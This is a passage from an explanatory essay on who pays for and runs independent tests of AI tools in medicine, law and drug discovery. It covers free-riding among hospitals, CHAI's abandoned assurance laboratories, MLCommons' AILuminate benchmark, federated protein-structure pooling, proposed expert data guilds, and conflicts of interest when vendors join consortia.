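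Organizations that pool data can also answer questions that one alone can't. Guha and colleagues cite a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC, the measure the Michigan team used for Epic's sepsis model, was 0.87 overall but only 0.77 for patients without a chest drain, who had not yet been treated and most needed the diagnosis. If a model finds 80% of such cases, a hospital with 20 of them could estimate that rate only to within about 18 percentage points, while ten hospitals with 200 between them could estimate it to within about 5.5.

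### Why everyone waits for someone else to pay

Suppose the 500-case evaluation set, which costs $112,500, would be worth $30,000 to each of ten hospitals because it would help them avoid a bad discharge-summary tool. The set is well worth building, since its total value is $300,000, but no hospital will pay for it alone. If some hospitals pay and all of them can use the results, the rest benefit without paying, which economists call free-riding.

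| Hospitals that pay | Cost to each | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $112,500 | −$82,500 | $30,000 |
| 3 | $37,500 | −$7,500 | $30,000 |
| 4 | $28,125 | $1,875 | $30,000 |
| 9 | $12,500 | $17,500 | $30,000 |
| 10 | $11,250 | $18,750 | – |

If all ten hospitals agree to pay, any one of them can raise its gain from $18,750 to $30,000 by dropping out, since the other nine will probably carry on. Those still paying have an incentive to leave until only four remain, when one more departure would end the project. Every hospital would rather be one of the six that pay nothing, so they may all wait for others to commit.

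The ten hospitals could sign a contract under which none of them pays unless all of them do. A hospital that refused would then get nothing. But the other nine would still gain $17,500 each by going ahead without it, so it might not believe that they would cancel.

Keeping the results for members is more effective, and Guha and colleagues expect a consortium of law firms to want "embargoes" on publication for this reason. But it wastes information. If 40 small clinics outside the group would each value the results at $2,000, the restriction loses $80,000 of benefit that would have cost almost nothing to provide. A lower fee for clinics would recover some of that, but patients and regulators still wouldn't see how the tools performed. A short embargo might be a fair compromise if the results come out before the vendor replaces the model.

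Hospitals also differ in size. If one large hospital system valued the set at $120,000, it would build the set alone, but would probably choose cases that resembled its own patients. Other hospitals would get a free test that might not suit them.

### Three ways to organize testing

Guha and colleagues propose three models for testing legal AI, each for a different level of resources. They don't think any one institution is best placed to do the testing.

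The most expensive option is a single independent institution with its own technical and legal experts. It would choose the tasks, test a range of products every year or so, and publish the results. It would follow the example of the US government's face recognition tests, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run periodically since 1994. Those tests began with prototypes and expanded to commercial systems as the technology matured. Guha and colleagues think a large foundation devoted to law could fill this role. NIST could also do so if it regained the capacity it lost in recent government cuts.

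With about a tenth of those resources, an institution could coordinate a consortium and leave the testing to its members. Public bodies would take the lead in choosing the tasks, academics would design the test, and law firms would supply money and lawyers. Vendors would give technical help, and bar associations could count the work towards lawyers' continuing education. The consortium would need many firms, which will join only if the tasks matter to them. Firms may also lose interest as they hire their own AI specialists.

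With a tenth of that budget, Guha and colleagues recommend grants for narrow projects, such as testing whether AI can identify enforceable lease clauses. They would give priority to tools used by people who can't afford a lawyer. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction can't test it first, whereas a large firm can run at least a basic test before buying a product.

Applying the first two models in law would be harder than it looks from their precedents. A computer can check whether two photographs show the same person. MLPerf, which Guha and colleagues offer as a pattern for the consortium, began in 2018 as a way to measure how fast hardware runs AI models, which doesn't require a lawyer. Their other pattern, the legal track of the Text Retrieval Conference, is closer to legal work. It dealt with e-discovery, the search for relevant documents in a lawsuit, which they name as the notable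 exception to the lack of public tests for practical legal work.

### The assurance laboratories that CHAI planned

At the end of 2023, the leaders of the US Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to test AI tools before hospitals bought them. The network could have given independent evaluators much of what they lack. Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* says the laboratories would be at member institutions such as Duke, Mayo Clinic and Stanford, which have both patient records and clinicians. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The nonprofit teaming up with Mayo on AI transparency*, CHAI would publish the results as "report cards" in a national registry.

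In October 2024, CHAI (2024) said it expected to have its process for certifying laboratories ready by the end of April 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes a meeting that same month at which about 80 people from member organizations were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay for the tests, and how hospitals with little money would get the findings. Meanwhile, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

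CHAI abandoned the plan in early 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had wrongly assumed clinicians would care most about testing tools before purchase, when they were more interested in monitoring those already in use. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models.

Free-riding may be part of the explanation, because a published test of a product helps every potential buyer, while a hospital that monitors its own tools gets most of the benefit itself. Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the only obstacle, since founding health systems had pledged $1.25 million to CHAI. But that would pay for only about 11 sets of 500 reference answers, not counting the cost of scoring products or running a laboratory.

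The closest thing to a working assurance laboratory came from a partnership with the company BeeKeeperAI in May 2025. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and Morehouse School of Medicine supplied records with identifying details removed, and BeeKeeperAI could test different vendors' heart failure models on them inside a secure system. According to Fierce Healthcare, this was probably very similar to what a single laboratory would have looked like, but its article reports no test results.

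CHAI did create a registry. Healthcare Dive reports that developers can add their tools for free by uploading a model card, a short document that describes a model and its performance. The registry may help hospitals compare products, but it falls well short of the original plan, in which an independent laboratory would have supplied the information.

CHAI has since released best-practice guides and testing frameworks. In July 2026 it also launched a programme to help public health agencies evaluate and adopt generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). Guides can help an agency run a better test, but the agency still has to find the cases and the experts. Anderson now considers proving that the tools work, not policy, to be the industry's biggest obstacle, Hughes reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill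 the evidence gap* (2026). States have begun to set up sandboxes, where companies can try out AI under supervision, and these may supply some of that proof.

Narrower projects may be more likely to succeed. The American Heart Association is developing an assessment laboratory with the company Dandelion Health, according to Fierce Healthcare. The laboratory covers only models that predict heart disease and related conditions, so its organizers need far fewer kinds of records and experts than CHAI would have needed.

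### What MLCommons has delivered

MLCommons grew out of the MLPerf project and became an organization in 2020. Its board includes academics and people from small and large companies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons built its AILuminate test, which checks whether chatbots give harmful answers to requests in 12 categories.

The English version has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 confidential ones for the official test. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice prompts and provides the rest on request. It also keeps reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official test and watch for signs that a model fits the old ones too closely. AVERI used some of the reserve prompts on Gemini. MLCommons owns the prompts, and its contracts bar suppliers from licensing them to anyone else.

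While building an earlier version of the benchmark, members found problems that could have given people a false sense of safety, and they had time to learn from them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing these problems. MLCommons now publishes grades for all the systems it has tested in English and French.

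AILuminate is therefore good evidence that a consortium can maintain a hidden test and publish results from it, but much weaker evidence about expert data. One of the 12 categories covers advice on health, law, finance and elections, but the graders check only whether an answer gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, not whether the advice is correct. A chatbot that gave the woman with the ulcer the wrong date to restart her blood thinner could pass if it also told her to consult a doctor.

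Checking accuracy would have been expensive. At $225 each, expert reference answers for the category's 2,000 prompts, across the practice and official tests, would cost $450,000. MLCommons also avoided the hardest part of pooling, getting members to hand over confidential records, by paying suppliers to invent the prompts. It has asked specialists for help in places, including an exploratory study in which psychiatrists at Stanford looked for unacceptable answers about suicide and self-harm that ordinary graders might miss. MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* also lists working groups on medical AI and financial services.

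MLCommons forbids anyone to publish AILuminate results other than those from the official test, which could hinder independent evaluators. The rule stops developers from advertising scores from the open practice prompts. But it also appears to stop a university group from publishing a serious failure it finds by running those prompts on a product. An exception for testers with no stake in the product would solve this without letting developers advertise their practice scores.

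### Drug companies that pool protein structures

Drug companies have pooled data they normally keep secret. They want AI models that predict how a ligand, here a possible drug molecule, attaches to a protein. Apheris (2025), a Berlin company that supplies the project's software, says that too few structures showing this attachment are available for training. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson therefore agreed to train OpenFold3, a model from Columbia University, on their private structures. Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025) announced that Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda had joined them.

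The five companies trained the model on 20,167 private structures, none of which left their owners' systems, according to Apheris' *AbbVie, J&J to add proprietary data to AI protein model*. They used federated learning, the training counterpart of federated evaluation, in which the model learns from each company's data where that data is stored. AbbVie, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have since started a second project. Apheris says the project's members will also contribute measurements of how strongly molecules bind to proteins and results from large screening experiments.

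These companies compete with each other, so their decision to expand the work suggests they found it worthwhile. Pooling data for training is also less prone to free-riding, because members can limit who gets the improved model, whereas a published test result is much harder to keep from non-members.

However, independent evaluators can't test a model on any of the 20,167 structures, though members can test one on their own. The same software could in principle run an outsider's model on held-back structures and return only the scores. The companies would need a reason to allow this, which might be that they also buy prediction tools from others and want to know which ones work.

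Outsiders can do more with a much smaller open collection. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, describes 717 new structures of proteins with ligands attached, which the OpenBind project released for testing models. The collection is less than 4% the size of the private pool, but anyone can use it to test models, at least until developers start training on it.

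### Guilds and regional tests

Companies and hospitals run most of these consortia, but professionals could also organize themselves. Nick Vincent, who argued that experts have bargaining power over AI companies, proposes "data guilds" that could grow out of medical societies, unions or other existing bodies. A guild would set standards for expert data, record who produced it, settle disputes about quality and negotiate with buyers. It could also refuse tasks its members considered unsafe.

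Vincent writes that AI companies got their training data by copying text from the web, without forming any lasting relationship with the people who wrote it. Vincent expects the need for fresh tests to make the companies build such relationships, either through data firms that hire individual contractors or through groups that represent the experts.

A guild with a steady supply of new cases could hold back a random sample each month for testing, which would reduce the problem of leaked questions. Vincent also expects good test cases to become valuable training data once they are old. A guild could license its retired cases to developers and use the money to write new ones, which would ease the free-rider problem. But this is still a proposal, and a guild that depended on sales to AI companies might hesitate to publish results that embarrassed those companies.

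Experts may also lack the skills to build a test. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) considers this problem in Latin America, where public institutions mostly buy AI developed elsewhere. A model trained on pictures of European or North American crops may misidentify the pests on a Colombian coffee farm, and the mistakes can go unnoticed without a local test.

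Building that test takes four kinds of expertise. For a tool that picks out medical terms in Mexican health records, for example:

1. A clinician has to decide which answers are correct.
2. A machine learning engineer has to turn those decisions into a format and a scoring rule.
3. A statistician has to make the sample representative.
4. A software developer has to make the test run reliably.

Few people have all four, so most clinicians, lawyers and farm specialists can't build a test alone. Daniel and colleagues call this the "Access Problem" and propose a shared website, LatamBoard, where institutions would publish tests for others to run. They say that no amount of technical funding will help if the experts remain shut out.

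That claim seems too strong. OpenAI and Alibaba had physicians write thousands of criteria while other people they employed did the engineering, and a consortium could divide the work the same way. The paper also offers no data on how many experts have tried to build tests and failed. But a rural clinic or a small bar association usually can't hire three specialists, so simpler software would help. Daniel and colleagues leave open who would pay for the computing and maintain the tests, as CHAI did with its laboratories. They acknowledge that their plan to publish tests openly and reuse them indefinitely also has a contamination problem.

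### Capture, cartels and vendors as members

The members that contribute most to a consortium may expect the most say in it. Guha and colleagues warn that a legal consortium could concentrate on tools for high-volume business transactions and neglect the needs of solo lawyers and public interest groups. Large firms could instead form a "rich" consortium with good tests and leave everyone else with a "poor" one. Letting a public body choose the tasks would reduce the first risk. The second is harder to prevent because nobody can force a large firm to share. Grants could, however, pay for the tests that the rich consortium had no interest in.

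Medicine is also divided between organizations that can afford to test AI and those that can't. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, designed its new AI certification to work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. A certified clinic may be better at managing AI, but if it can't afford testing, it still needs someone else's results.

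Critics including the investment firm a16z argued that large CHAI members such as Google, Microsoft and Mayo Clinic could use the laboratories to control which products reached the market. In October 2025, two senior US health officials accused CHAI of acting as a "quasi-regulatory" body, and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called it a "cartel". Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI. Anderson replied that people had mistaken an interest in transparency for a wish to be a gatekeeper.

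CHAI never got the power to make vendors seek its approval. A private group with that power could keep out competitors, but Fierce Healthcare's account contains no example of CHAI blocking a product or fixing a price. The dispute is better evidence that a consortium can quickly lose political support if it seems to be taking over a regulator's job.

Antitrust law usually allows competing hospitals to share the cost of a test, but they take a much bigger legal risk if they also agree on which product to buy or how much to pay for it. A consortium can reduce that risk by admitting any vendor on the same terms and letting each member make its own purchases.

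The danger is greater for guilds, because US law generally protects collective bargaining by employees but not by independent contractors, and most hired experts are contractors. In 1990, in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until their fees rose. A guild that organized the kind of boycott Vincent describes could face a similar case. A guild would probably be safer negotiating over credit, quality standards and the right to work for outside testers than over pay. Vincent also recognizes that guilds could become cartels or set entry requirements that shut out capable people.

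The most direct conflict of interest arises when a consortium's members sell the products it tests. About three quarters of CHAI's members come from industry, according to its *Who we are*. Fierce Healthcare reports that some start-ups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. At MLCommons, staff from Google and Meta helped write the AILuminate paper, and one of the three chairs worked at Google. Both companies' models were in the first round of tests, and companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their own models included.

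MLCommons uses several AI judges to score the answers together, so that no single developer's model decides the result. It prohibits developers from advertising a grade for a version that differs from the one tested, and can ban those that break the rules. But it keeps secret exactly which judges it uses and how it combines their verdicts, so that developers can't train against them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the panel favours anyone.

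The grading scale is also more lenient than its labels suggest. Every grade except the top one depends on how a system compares with a reference based on the two best-scoring small open models. If the reference gives harmful answers to 4% of the prompts, a system with a 5% rate still earns a "Good". Ghosh and colleagues chose this method partly so that at least two widely accessible systems would earn "Good" or better. That may encourage developers to take part, but a buyer deciding whether a tool is safe enough would learn more from its rate of harmful answers than from its grade.

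A consortium that excluded vendors altogether would lose money, engineers and sometimes access to the products. CASP takes a more practical approach and bars assessors from judging a category they compete in. A hospital or legal consortium could likewise accept vendors' money and technical help but bar them from choosing cases, scoring answers or withdrawing a product after seeing its result.
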